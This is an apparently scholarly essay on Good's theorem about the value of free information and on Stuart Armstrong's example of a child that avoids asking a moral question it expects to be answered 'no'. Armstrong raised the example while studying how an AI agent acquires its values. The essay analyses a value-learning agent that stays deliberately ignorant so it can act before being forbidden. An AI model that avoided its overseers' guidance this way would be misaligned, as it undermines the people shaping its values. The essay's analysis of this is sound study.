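# Can a Bayesian expected-utility agent refuse to ask a moral question whose answer it expects?

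## Bayesian choice and the value of free information

Bayesian decision theory is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and utilities to the possible outcomes, according to how much it wants each one. It revises its probabilities by a fixed rule when it learns something, and it chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Philosophers and statisticians have used these two rules to explain why people do well to gather information before they decide. The best-known explanation is the British statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice the agent has yet to make.

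Moral questions seem to supply a counterexample to Good's theorem. In *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) described a child who strongly suspects that its parents would call stealing a cookie wrong, and so doesn't ask before stealing it. Asking is supposedly free, and the answer bears on what the child ought to do. Yet Armstrong, who was studying how an artificial agent might acquire its values, maintained that the child can be a perfectly good Bayesian. If he is right, one of the theorem's premises must fail for the child, and we need the exact statement of the theorem to find out which one.

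### States, acts and expected utility

The usual framework is that of L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out in a few lines. States are ways the world might be that lie outside the agent's control and about which the agent is uncertain, such as whether it will rain this afternoon. Outcomes are what the agent ultimately cares about, such as whether it gets wet on its walk. An act is a function from states to outcomes: for every state, it fixes what happens if the agent does this thing in that state. Write H₁, H₂ and so on for the relevant states, exactly one of which is true, and u(A, Hᵢ) for the utility of the outcome that act A has in state Hᵢ. The expected utility of A is then the sum of these utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state:

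EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) u(A, Hᵢ)

Torsell draws attention to a neglected 1931 paper on the subject by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. She gave the example of a photographer who must decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take his pictures only in fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 in fine weather and −4 in rain, and staying at home is worth 0. If the photographer gives fine weather a probability of 0.3, the trip has an expected utility of 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, so he should go, but only by a small margin.

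Savage showed that such numbers can be derived from an agent's preferences. If the agent's preferences among a rich enough set of acts obey a few coherence constraints, there is exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and its unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The constraints require the preferences to be consistent with one another but place almost no limit on what the agent may care about. An agent that dislikes being told something, regardless of whether it is true, can satisfy all of them.

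### Learning and the average of one's future opinions

The rule for learning is conditionalization. When the agent learns that E is true, and learns nothing else, it moves to the probabilities that it already had conditional on E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

In another of Hosiasson's examples, somebody draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. Twelve of the fifty-two cards are court cards (jacks, queens and kings), so the probability that this is one of them is 3/13. An observer then notices a mark on the back of the card and already knows that only one in five of the marked cards is a court card, so the probability falls to 1/5.

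Before the closer look, the observer could not have expected the probability of a court card to fall on average. Suppose that twenty cards in the pack bear the mark, four of them court cards. Then eight of the thirty-two unmarked cards are court cards, and a clean back would have raised the probability to 1/4. Before looking, the observer has a 20/52 chance of ending at 1/5 and a 32/52 chance of ending at 1/4. The weighted average is 4/52 + 8/52 = 3/13, which is the probability the observer started with.

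The same is true of any observation whose possible results E₁, E₂ and so on exclude one another and between them cover every case. The present probability of H equals the average of the probabilities that the agent expects to have after looking. This rule is the conservation of expected evidence, and its proof takes two lines:

Σₖ P(Eₖ) P(H | Eₖ) = Σₖ P(H and Eₖ)

= P(H)

The first line follows from the definition of conditional probability, and the second from the fact that exactly one of the Eₖ is true. A commenter on Armstrong's *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* pointed out that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had called this rule Belief Reflection.

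A Bayesian may expect a particular answer, but it cannot expect the answers on average to push its opinion in a particular direction. Suppose an agent is 0.9 sure that an act is wrong and trusts its adviser completely. It expects with probability 0.9 to hear "wrong" and rise to 1, and with probability 0.1 to hear "permissible" and drop to 0, so its average opinion after the answer is still 0.9. This average covers only the possible answers to a question that the agent does ask. The two-line proof compares the agent before and after the same observation, and does not compare asking with not asking.

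### Good's theorem

Good wrote his three-page note in reply to a problem that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Someone considering a bet on the horse Eclipse can calculate the probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey will ride him, or given that fact and many others. If probability is a logical relation between statements, as some philosophers held, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence. The problem was to explain why anyone should prefer to bet using the figure based on more evidence. Good answered that a bettor who maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by finding out more first, as long as finding out is free.

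Here is the argument, as Torsell reconstructs it, with the notation slightly simplified. An agent must choose among acts A₁, A₂ and so on. Before it chooses, it may make an observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. If it chooses at once, it takes the act that is best by its present probabilities, and the value of doing so is

V(now) = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ)

If it looks first, it will take whichever act is best by its revised probabilities, and this may be a different act for each result. The value of looking is the average over the results:

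V(look) = Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ)

The two formulas become comparable once they contain the same quantities. Let g(j, k) stand for Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ), which is the part that act Aⱼ earns in the cases where the result is Eₖ. In V(look), move the factor P(Eₖ) inside the maximum, which is allowed because it is never negative, and multiply it by P(Hᵢ | Eₖ). The product is P(Hᵢ and Eₖ), so

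V(look) = Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k)

In V(now), replace P(Hᵢ) by Σₖ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ), which is the conservation of expected evidence over again. This gives

V(now) = maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

V(look) and V(now) differ only in the order of adding up and picking the best. Let A* be the best act if the agent chooses at once. For each result Eₖ, the best act for that result does at least as well as A*. Adding these inequalities over all the results gives V(look) ≥ V(now). The two are equal only if some single act is among the best whatever the result; otherwise looking is strictly better. Informally, an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done anyway, and sometimes it will see reason to do something better.

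Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, sum up the proof by observing that the average of the maxima is at least as high as the maximum of the averages. In their example, urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from, and the agent may take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

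| | Urn X | Urn Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Do not bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

An agent that must decide without knowing which urn it is compares the average payoffs of betting and declining, and it bets, with an expectation of 1. An agent that will learn which urn it is before deciding will bet on X and decline on Y, so its expectation beforehand is 1.5. Weaker information is worth less. If X holds eight black marbles and two white, and Y the reverse, the bet is worth 2.2 on learning X and −0.2 on learning Y, so the agent that looks expects half of 2.2, or 1.1, compared with 1 without looking. Bradley and Steele point out that the theorem concerns the expectation before the news arrives, and that particular pieces of news can still be bad. An agent that learns that the urn is Y, for example, sees its expectation drop from 1 to 0.

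Good claimed little originality for the result, which had several precedents. Frank Ramsey had proved a version of it in the 1920s, in a manuscript published decades later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), Hosiasson argued along similar lines in 1931, Savage proved the theorem in 1954, and Raiffa and Schlaifer treated the value of sampling in 1961. Ramsey's proof is graphical. He plotted the expected utility of the best available act against the probability p of some unknown proposition, which gives a curve that bends upwards. Information replaces p with one of two other probabilities, whose average must be p, and the value of having the information lies on the straight line between the two corresponding points of the curve. That line runs above the curve, and the vertical distance between them at p is the gain from looking.

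### What the proof takes for granted

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a 2021 blog post, rejects the unqualified conclusion as plainly false, then examines what the proof assumes. Few people who work on the theorem would object. Skyrms had already set out most of these assumptions, without disputing them, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), and the following list draws heavily on his work.

1. The information is free. The agent gives up no money, time or effort to get it.
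2. Learning changes neither the options nor their utilities. The same acts and the same numbers u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ) stand in both formulas. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to tell you the end of the novel you are reading, or the plans for your surprise party. Here the knowledge itself spoils the outcome. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello must keep a match dry until the moment comes to use it. Asked one last time whether he is sure of the match, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check.
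3. The choice to look does not bear on the state. Looking must not bring about one state rather than another, and the agent must not treat its own decision to look as evidence about which state holds. Otherwise the P(Hᵢ) in V(now) and the P(Hᵢ) behind V(look) are different numbers. (Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box according to what it foresaw the agent would choose, causes trouble at this point for some decision theories.)
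4. What the agent learns forms a partition. In every case exactly one of the possible results occurs, and the agent learns that result and no other. If an adviser sometimes says nothing, then silence is one of the results and the agent must take account of it as such.
5. The agent is certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns and will then maximise expected utility. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act on offer. Neither of them should look.

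Many authors treat the second item as part of the first. For example, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) defines cost-free learning as learning that leaves the agent's options and utility function unchanged. By this definition, the spoiled novel is not a counterexample, because the information was not free. For moral questions it is safer to keep the two items separate, because a question can be free to ask and still change what the later act is worth to the asker. Refusing to ask such a question needs a different explanation from refusing to pay for an answer.

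Some of Good's premises can be weakened. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to agents who learn nothing for certain, as when a parent's frown makes "wrong" more probable without settling the matter. Skyrms went further and dropped all assumptions about what prompts the change of opinion. The agent need only regard the coming change as learning, meaning that its present probability for a proposition, given that it will later assign that proposition probability x, is x. The conservation of expected evidence follows from this, and Good's theorem follows from conservation and the upward bend of Ramsey's curve. The requirement that the agent be certain how it will update is harder to weaken. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent with doubts about this can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant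 information. Bradley and Steele discuss agents with imprecise probabilities, who may even pay to avoid such information.

### Moral questions as questions of fact

The proof does not depend on what the states are about, so one state can be that a certain act is permissible and the other that it is wrong. If which state holds does not depend on whether the agent asks or on what the agent does afterward, then asking a reliable adviser is like looking to see which urn it is, and every step of Good's argument applies.

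MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord built a general theory of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An agent that is unsure which moral theory is true gives each theory a probability. Each theory gives each act a degree of choice-worthiness, roughly the strength of the moral reasons for doing it. Where the theories permit the calculation, the agent should take the act with the highest expected choice-worthiness. This is the expected-utility formula with moral theories in place of states. For example, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that failing to give to the distant poor is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. Under the theory in *Moral Uncertainty*, someone who finds Singer's claim only moderately credible should still give substantially, because keeping the money risks a grave wrong, while giving it away risks only a moderate sacrifice that was not needed.

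If reasoning of this sort settled every practical question, moral information would be worthless, because the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned. Some philosophers have drawn nearly that conclusion about particular topics, such as vegetarianism, which looked like a safe choice because hardly any moral view forbids it. *Moral Uncertainty* replies that buying meat increases demand and so brings more animals into existence, some of which (perhaps cows and sheep) may have fairly happy lives. Certain consequentialist views therefore imply that it is wrong not to buy their meat, while some non-consequentialist views imply that it is wrong to buy it. Good's inequality is strict when different answers call for different acts, as they do here, so a study of how to act under moral uncertainty also bears on the value of moral enquiry.

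However, Good's theorem carries over to moral questions on the assumption that moral theories share a common unit of choice-worthiness, and that this unit stays the same before and after the answer. An ordinal theory only ranks acts from better to worse, while a cardinal theory also fixes how large one difference is compared with another, but on its own scale. MacAskill and colleagues hold that the right way to decide depends on whether the theories are ordinal, cardinal, or cardinal and comparable with one another, and an agent can simply add up probability times choice-worthiness across theories only in the last case. Without a common unit, combining "one theory favours the act by 1" with "the other opposes it by 1" is like adding metres to degrees.

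### Asking and not asking

Let an act be worth 1 if it is permissible and −1 if it is wrong, and let abstaining be worth 0 in either case. The agent thinks the act is wrong with probability 0.9. It can ask someone who always answers correctly, and asking is free.

| Plan | If permissible (0.1) | If wrong (0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Abstain without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
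| Ask, then act only if permissible | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent should ask. It will very likely hear the answer it expects and abstain, as it would have done anyway, but there is a one-in-ten chance it will learn that it is free to do something worth doing. In general, if p is the probability of "wrong", acting without asking is worth 1 − 2p and asking first is worth 1 − p. Compared with the better of acting and abstaining without asking, asking first gains the smaller of p and 1 − p. This gain is greatest at p = 0.5, where the agent is most in doubt, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 1, asking and abstaining are both worth 0, so asking gains nothing and the agent abstains.

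The value of −1 for a wrong act was arbitrary, and −k could take its place for any positive k. Acting without asking is then worth 1 − p − kp, so k can decide whether an agent that is not allowed to ask should act. At p = 0.1, for example, it should act if k is 1 and abstain if k is 20. Asking first is still worth 1 − p, so the gain from asking is the smaller of 1 − p and kp, which is positive for every k as long as the agent is in any doubt. An agent that has trouble comparing the badness of a wrong with the goodness of a permitted pleasure can therefore still know that a free and reliable answer is worth having, but it cannot work out how much it should give up to get one.

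An agent may still have ordinary reasons not to ask. One is that asking may take more trouble than it is worth. If the trouble is equivalent to a loss of 0.05 and p is 0.99, the expected gain of 0.01 does not cover it. Another is that the adviser may make mistakes. Suppose the adviser answers correctly with probability r whichever state holds, and that r and p are both above one half. After hearing "permissible", the agent will act if that now looks better than abstaining, so the gain from asking is r − p, or zero if r is smaller than p. An agent that is 0.9 sure of "wrong" learns nothing useful from an adviser who is right nine times in ten, since a favourable answer would only bring it to an even chance. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, would replace the advice to look before you leap with the advice to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". That standard also allows the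 agent not to ask in these cases, because no answer it could get with a worthwhile amount of trouble would change what it does.

In all these cases the silent agent abstains. It does not ask because it is already doing what it expects to be told to do. At worst, when asking is free and p is below 1, it passes up a small expected gain. The agent in the puzzle is also silent, but it goes on to do what it expects to hear condemned. In the table that plan is worth −0.8, which is 0.9 less than asking and 0.8 less than abstaining without asking. At p = 1 it is worth −1. Costs and unreliable advisers do not help to explain this plan, since they are reasons not to ask and do not make the act look any better.

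The plan can be faulted without Good's theorem, because the agent's confidence that the answer would be "wrong" rests on evidence it already has. Bradley and Steele distinguish the maxim that one should seek further evidence when it is free from the maxim that one should base one's beliefs on all the evidence one has, and they think Good conflated the two. At p = 0.9, an agent that abstains without asking fails, at most, to seek free evidence. If it acts without asking, it chooses the option with the lowest expected utility given its present probabilities, which expected-utility maximisation forbids even without considering the value of further information.

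Such an agent can therefore count as an expected-utility maximiser only if the numbers in the table are wrong for it. Either the act has a higher utility for the agent while nobody has told it the answer, or the act is less likely to be wrong while the agent has not asked.

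## A child who does not ask before taking a cookie

In Armstrong's example, a child assigns a value of 0 to leaving a cookie alone, 1 to stealing it without having been told not to, and −1 to stealing it after being told not to. The child gets its morality mainly from its parents and expects them to say no, so it takes the cookie without asking. Armstrong gave no value for taking the cookie with permission. His description of stealing it without having been told not to could be stretched to cover this case, so we assume that it is also worth 1.

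### What an answer costs the child

Let p be the probability that the parents would say no. The child can do four things.

| Plan | Value at p = 0.9 | Value at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steal without asking | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the cookie without asking | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then take it only with permission | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask, then take it whatever the answer | −0.8 | −1 |

A child who asks does best to obey the answer, so asking has an expected utility of 1 − p, where p is the probability the child assigns to a "no". Taking the cookie without asking has a utility of 1 whatever the parents think. Asking therefore lowers the child's expected utility by p, which is 0.9 when the child is nearly sure of a "no" and 1 when it is certain.

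The exact numbers matter little. If permission made the cookie taste better, so that taking it with permission was worth v, the child at p = 0.9 would ask only if v were above 10, and at p = 1 no value of v would be high enough. The −1 could be −100, since a child that hears "no" leaves the cookie alone anyway. Even a child that is almost sure of permission does better not to ask, because at p = 0.01 asking is worth 0.99, which is still less than 1. If a parent were about to announce the rule unprompted, the child at p = 0.9 would give up anything worth less than 0.9 to avoid hearing it.

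The child's table differs in only one entry from that of the agent at the end of the previous section. When the true answer is "wrong", acting without asking is worth 1 to the child, whereas it was worth −1 to that agent.

This change is enough to take the child outside Good's theorem, whose proof uses the same utilities whether the agent chooses at once or looks first. The parents would say no with probability 0.9, and in those cases stealing silently adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the child's expected utility, while stealing after asking adds 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The proof assumes that an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done anyway. After hearing "no", the child can still steal the cookie, but it can't steal it without having heard "no". The theorem's other premises hold: asking takes no effort, it doesn't change what the parents think, the answer is either yes or no, and the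 child updates and chooses as a Bayesian should.

So the child does not violate expected-utility theory. A critic might deny that the two thefts differ enough for a rational agent to value them differently, but Savage's constraints on preference allow an agent to do so.

### What the parents would say and what is wrong for the child

Armstrong had earlier described the child's behaviour as a failure to conserve expected moral evidence. Some readers understood immediately, but others were puzzled because the agents he had defined seemed to be Bayesian, and a Bayesian conserves expected evidence automatically. In 2014 he concluded that both groups were right.

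They were thinking of different propositions. One is that the parents would say no if the child asked. The other is that stealing the cookie is wrong by the child's standard, which counts a theft as wrong only once a parent has said so. Here is the probability the child can expect to end up assigning to each when p = 0.9.

| Proposition | If the child asks | If it does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents would say no | 0.9 | 0.9 |
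| Stealing is wrong for me | 0.9 | 0 |

The child's probability for what the parents would say averages 0.9 after it asks, as it did for the earlier agent with its trusted adviser, and stays at 0.9 if it doesn't ask. The readers who insisted that a Bayesian must conserve expected evidence were right about this proposition. For the proposition in the lower row, the child can choose between an expected probability of 0.9 and one of 0 by choosing whether to ask.

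The lower row is also consistent with the laws of probability. Suppose the child is undecided and thinks it equally likely to ask or not ask. It then assigns a probability of 0.45 to stealing being wrong for it, which is the average of 0.9 and 0, as conservation requires. When the child decides, that probability changes to 0.9 or 0, just as deciding to make tea raises the probability that there will be tea. Armstrong gave the example of what he would do in the next ten seconds. His decisions dramatically change the expected value of that, which doesn't make him a worse Bayesian. An agent's expected probability for a fact is guaranteed to be the same under all its acts only if those acts don't affect the fact.

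We can also redo the calculation with "stealing is wrong for me" as the uncertain state. Theft is then worth −1 if it is wrong and 1 if it is not, whether or not the child has asked, so the utilities stay fixed as Good requires. However, the choice to ask now affects the state, which violates another of his premises. The totals are still 1 for silent theft and 0.1 for asking, so they don't depend on whether we say that asking lowers the value of the theft or that asking can make the theft wrong.

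### A morality that depends on pulsars

If the child is a sound Bayesian, its behaviour can be a mistake only by some other standard. Armstrong found that standard in what we want from value loading, his term for the process by which an agent acquires its values from evidence. He argued that values should be independent of many contingent facts. The child's rule is that stealing cookies is wrong if and only if the child asks about it. Armstrong compared this with a rule that stealing cookies is wrong if and only if the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars (collapsed stars that emit regular radio pulses). An agent could follow the pulsar rule consistently, but it is not the kind of thing we mean by a value, and Armstrong thought the same of the child's rule.

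The two rules fail in different ways. Suppose an agent applies the pulsar rule to the number of pulsars in the galaxy last year, and thinks that number is equally likely to be odd or even. Stealing is worth 1 to the agent if the number was odd and −1 if it was even. Stealing without counting then has an expected value of 0, while counting first is worth 0.5, so the agent will want to count when counting has no downside. It has no motive to stay ignorant, even though its morality is absurd. The child has a much more ordinary morality but stays ignorant, because its own choice determines whether it is guilty under the rule.

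Armstrong used pulsars again to make this point. He can't change his expected estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year. If he were super-powerful, he could change his estimate for next year by building or destroying some. He asks a value-learning agent to treat its expected morality like last year's pulsars, as something independent of its decisions. The pulsar rule meets this requirement, so anyone who wants to exclude it must also appeal to a view about what matters.

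Armstrong then concluded that conservation of expected moral evidence would hold automatically if morality were real and objective, and that we should require it when we construct moral systems in practice. Taken literally, the claim about objective morality is too strong. What the parents will say on Friday is an objective fact that anyone can check, but a child that sulks from Monday to Thursday may cause them to say yes. Armstrong's argument needs the moral facts to be independent of what the agent does. One reader suggested that values would also have to be immutable, but this is unnecessary, because facts can change without the agent's acts changing them, as the tides do.

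Independence alone does not make the child ask. Suppose the child is 0.9 sure that stealing is objectively wrong and knows that asking cannot change that. It may still value stealing without asking at 1 and stealing after its parents have said it is wrong at −1, because it minds disobeying them but does not mind doing wrong. Its moral opinions satisfy the conservation rule, but it steals without asking. For the child to ask, its utilities must depend on whether stealing is actually wrong, so that a wrongful theft is worth −1 to it whether or not anyone has said so. Armstrong's requirement covers this only if the agent's "morality" includes the utility function it acts on as well as its opinions about right and wrong.

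With both parts in place, knowing what the parents would say affects the child's choice in the same way as hearing them say it. A child that is 0.9 sure of a "no" now values taking the cookie without asking at −0.8 and prefers to ask. If it is certain of a "no", it doesn't take the cookie and has no need to ask.

Requiring that morality not depend on the agent's decisions keeps the child from changing the moral standard by its choices, but whether the child meets that standard still depends on what it does about the cookie. Some of Armstrong's readers confused these two things when they worried that such an agent would have to believe it is already good or already bad, no matter what it does.

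### Perhaps the child only fears punishment

A simpler explanation is that the child avoids asking so that, if caught, it can still say it didn't know. Most parents don't punish on suspicion. If they think there is a 50% chance that the child knew it was misbehaving, they give it a warning rather than half the usual punishment. A child that asks and is told "no" loses that excuse, because its parents then have evidence that it knew.

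This explanation can reproduce Armstrong's utilities. Suppose, for example, that the cookie is worth 1 and the parents discover half of all thefts. When they catch a child, they impose a penalty of 4 if the child defied a refusal and no penalty if the child didn't ask. Stealing without asking is then worth 1, and stealing after a refusal is worth 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. The child doesn't need any moral attitude to have these utilities.

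If this account is right, the child isn't unsure about morality in any way that matters to it, and the parents' answer is more a liability than moral information. Good's theorem again fails because asking changes what the theft is worth. But the remedy would be different. The parents could punish silent theft as heavily as defiance whenever they would have said no, without any requirement on how the child learns its values. Silent theft would then be worth −1 in those cases, and at p = 0.9 the child would choose asking, worth 0.1, over stealing, worth −0.8.

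Armstrong conceded that the example wasn't perfect but defended it as easy to grasp. The two explanations do predict different behavior if the child can find out in secret. Suppose the house rules hang inside a cupboard door and nobody will know whether the child has read them. A child who only fears punishment has no reason to avoid reading them, but also gains nothing by it. Armstrong's argument is about a child for whom the theft itself becomes worse after seeing the rule. That child will keep the cupboard shut.

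### Is an expected answer not already evidence?

Another objection is that the child cannot stay ignorant by not asking. If it confidently predicts that its parents will say "wrong", that prediction is already evidence that stealing is wrong, and the child should act on it now. At p = 1, hearing the answer would give the child no further evidence.

The objection is correct for a child that treats its parents as witnesses. If the child thinks they reliably report a fact that was already true before they spoke, being 0.9 sure that they would say "wrong" makes it about 0.9 sure that stealing is wrong. But the objection assumes this link between what the parents would say and what is wrong, and the child lacks it. Armstrong told a puzzled reader that being told is not the same as knowing that we would be told. Bayesian updating takes the child from its evidence to a probability for what the parents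 would say. A separate rule takes it from there to a view about what is wrong, and that rule can make the theft wrong when the parents *would* object or only when they *have* objected. Probability theory allows either rule. Armstrong thought the second was a stupid way to reason, though he noted that plenty of children and adults reason that way, and he concluded that anyone who wants a learner to use the first must build it in.

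### Answers that report and answers that command

Sometimes it makes sense to care whether the parents have actually spoken. In David Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), a philosopher writing a mediocre paper asks a colleague to read the draft. The colleague has no interest in the topic and had no reason to read the draft before, but the request alone creates one. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving and distinguishes it from two more familiar ways of giving people reasons.

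In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, a later restatement of his view, Enoch imagines that he is about to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him when a friend points out how the scene would affect the atmosphere in the department. The friend gives him a reason only in the epistemic sense, by drawing his attention to one that already existed. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less of it in what Enoch calls the triggering sense. They already had a reason to save money, and she changed the circumstances so that it now applies to milk. Parents who punish defiance also trigger a reason, since the child already had a reason to avoid punishment.

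If the cookies are for guests, a parent's "no" may simply inform the child of a reason that existed before the child asked. If the parents' only objection is that they would rather decide such things themselves, "no" may be a command that creates a duty. In that case, a child who has not heard an answer has no such duty, and Armstrong's 1 and −1 may be the right values for the child to have.

Enoch's analysis makes the child's position fairly easy to defend. He thinks robust reason-giving is a special case of triggering. The colleague has a standing reason to (read the draft if Enoch asks), and the request triggers it. Likewise, the child has a standing reason to (leave the cookie if its parents forbid taking it). The child complies with that reason if it leaves the cookie, but also if its parents never forbid taking it. Similarly, a driver has a standing reason to stop if a pedestrian steps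 into the road, and he does nothing wrong by taking a street with no pedestrians.

Enoch, following Mark Schroeder, also discusses another explanation of how a command can create a duty. For a divine command theorist, to have a duty to do something is simply to be commanded by God to do it, and the duty does not depend on a prior duty to obey. A child who held the same theory about its parents would be right to think that it does nothing wrong unless it breaks a command. Enoch finds this explanation wholly implausible for his own requests, and few people would accept it for parents, but the theory is coherent and a Bayesian can hold it.

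Peter (2015), in *Second-personal Reason-giving*, accepts that some robust reasons reduce to triggered ones but denies that all of them do. She thinks the reasons people create by addressing one another matter when other reasons leave it uncertain what someone ought to do. On this view, the parents' answer would create a new reason mainly when it is otherwise unclear whether the child should take the cookie. If the child already has conclusive reason to leave the cookie for the guests, that reason applies whether or not the child asks.

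Most refusals probably report and command at once, and then we need to know how much of the wrong depends on the refusal. Suppose the parents would say no. Let the cookie be worth 1 to the child, let w be the cost of whatever was wrong with taking it beforehand, and let d be the further cost of disobeying. A silent theft is worth 1 − w in these cases, and a theft after a refusal is worth 1 − w − d. Assume that w and d together exceed 1, so that a child that hears "no" will obey. Over all cases,

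value of stealing in silence = 1 − pw

value of asking first = 1 − p

For any nonzero probability of a "no", silence is better when w is below 1 and asking is better when w is above 1. Armstrong's child has w = 0 and d = 2, while the agent of the previous section had w = 2 and d = 0. With w = 1.5 and d = 0.5, the child should ask, even though disobedience makes the theft worse. The child's silence is therefore morally defensible only if taking the cookie would have been worth it if the parents had no say. If it is itself wrong to evade an authority one knows would object, that wrong should be included in w.

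Armstrong's word "steal" suggests that w is not zero, because it implies that the cookie belongs to someone else, and taking other people's property is usually wrong unless the owner has agreed. Under this rule, taking the cookie without asking is worth −1 even if the parents would have agreed, while asking is still worth 1 − p, so the child should ask whenever there is some chance of a "yes". Here too the child's choice affects the expected probability that taking the cookie is wrong, which is 1 if it says nothing and 0.9 if it asks. The conservation rule therefore fails, and this gives the child a reason to ask. When an answer creates moral facts, an agent gains by staying silent only if everything is allowed until somebody forbids it.

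Authorities sometimes prefer not to be asked. A manager who pays his staff by sales may be happy that nobody asks him about unscrupulous methods, which he would forbid if asked. If these methods become wrong only when he forbids them, his staff have done nothing wrong so far. It seems more likely that cheating customers was already wrong, and that his silence only gives everyone an excuse.

Armstrong's requirement is thus right when the answers report values that don't depend on what anyone says. He was describing an agent that gets its morality from what people tell it, and whose designers intend those statements as evidence about such values. When the answers are commands, an agent can fail the requirement because it correctly recognizes that it hasn't yet been given an order.

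### People who choose not to know

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced a game that economists have used to test whether people avoid moral information. A participant chooses between option A, which pays him $6, and option B, which pays him $5. His choice also determines whether another person receives $1 or $5, but he doesn't know which option gives which amount. In one case, A gives the other person $1 and B gives $5, so their interests conflict. In the other case, A gives the other person $5 and B gives $1, so A is better for both. The participant can click a button to find out, for free, which case he is in. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of participants in the original study chose without clicking. Across 14 published studies that used the game, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) did the same, although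 the rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of experiments covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, according to its abstract. About 40% chose not to learn how their actions would affect others. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that people who were given this information were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who could avoid it. Vu and colleagues read the evidence as consistent with people staying ignorant as an excuse to act selfishly while still thinking well of themselves. Fear of other people's disapproval is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, confirmed the original findings in a double-blind experiment.

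If self-image is the motive, these people resemble Armstrong's child. Clicking doesn't change either person's payment, but it changes what the selfish option is worth to someone who would have to see himself choose it. So Good's premise that utilities are fixed fails for them too.

In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) estimated that concern for one's image accounts for only 14% to 34% of the avoidance. They got this estimate by comparing two versions of the game in six studies with 6,421 participants. In the standard version, between 62% and 73% avoided the information. In the other version, the money that would have gone to the participant went to a third person. Participants could not gain by acting selfishly and so needed no excuse, but between 41% and 56% still chose without looking. In a further version, both payments went to the participant, so the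 information could only help them earn more, but 55% still ignored it.

Laziness, inattention and confusion probably explain much of the rest. When Exley and Kessler made participants decide whether to look before they could choose an option, avoidance in the ordinary game fell from 65% to 21%. Someone who skips the information because he hasn't thought about it gives no evidence about how much he values ignorance, and someone who skips it because the extra click is a nuisance is weighing the information against the small effort of getting it.

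Unlike the child, even the deliberate avoiders don't know what they would find. In Exley and Kessler's studies the two cases were equally likely, so a participant who declined to look could hope that his choice harmed nobody. The child is nearly or completely sure of the answer and still avoids hearing it.

People sometimes do this too, at least outside morality. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) mentions people who know their bank account is empty and would rather not look at the balance, and authors who know a journal has rejected their paper and leave the reviewers' comments unread. It also cites a study of investors, who were more likely to log in to their accounts several times over a weekend when the stock market was up. The market was closed, so logging in again showed them nothing new.

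## A traveller whose preferences depend on what he turned down

Armstrong's child stays within expected-utility theory because its table has separate entries for stealing before a "no" and stealing after one. A critic could reply that there is only one theft of one cookie, which the child values at 1 on some occasions and at −1 on others. Whether the child is consistent therefore depends on which differences between two situations we count as making them different outcomes, so that an agent may prefer one to the other. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem, called the individuation of outcomes, in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of a traveller called Maurice.

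### Maurice's circle

Maurice can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. If the choice is between home and Rome, he stays at home, because cities bore him. If it is between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome, because mountains frighten him. If it is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying behind would be cowardly. (Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't strike him as cowardly, only as cultured.) With ≻ for "is preferred to", his preferences are

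home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

This violates one of Savage's constraints, transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. No utilities can represent Maurice's preferences, since the utility of home would have to be higher than itself. Yet his explanation makes some sense, as Filipović (2024) remarks in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, and it is hard to call him irrational.

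The usual repair is to treat staying at home as two outcomes, one in which Maurice could have gone mountaineering, and so is a coward, and one in which he couldn't.

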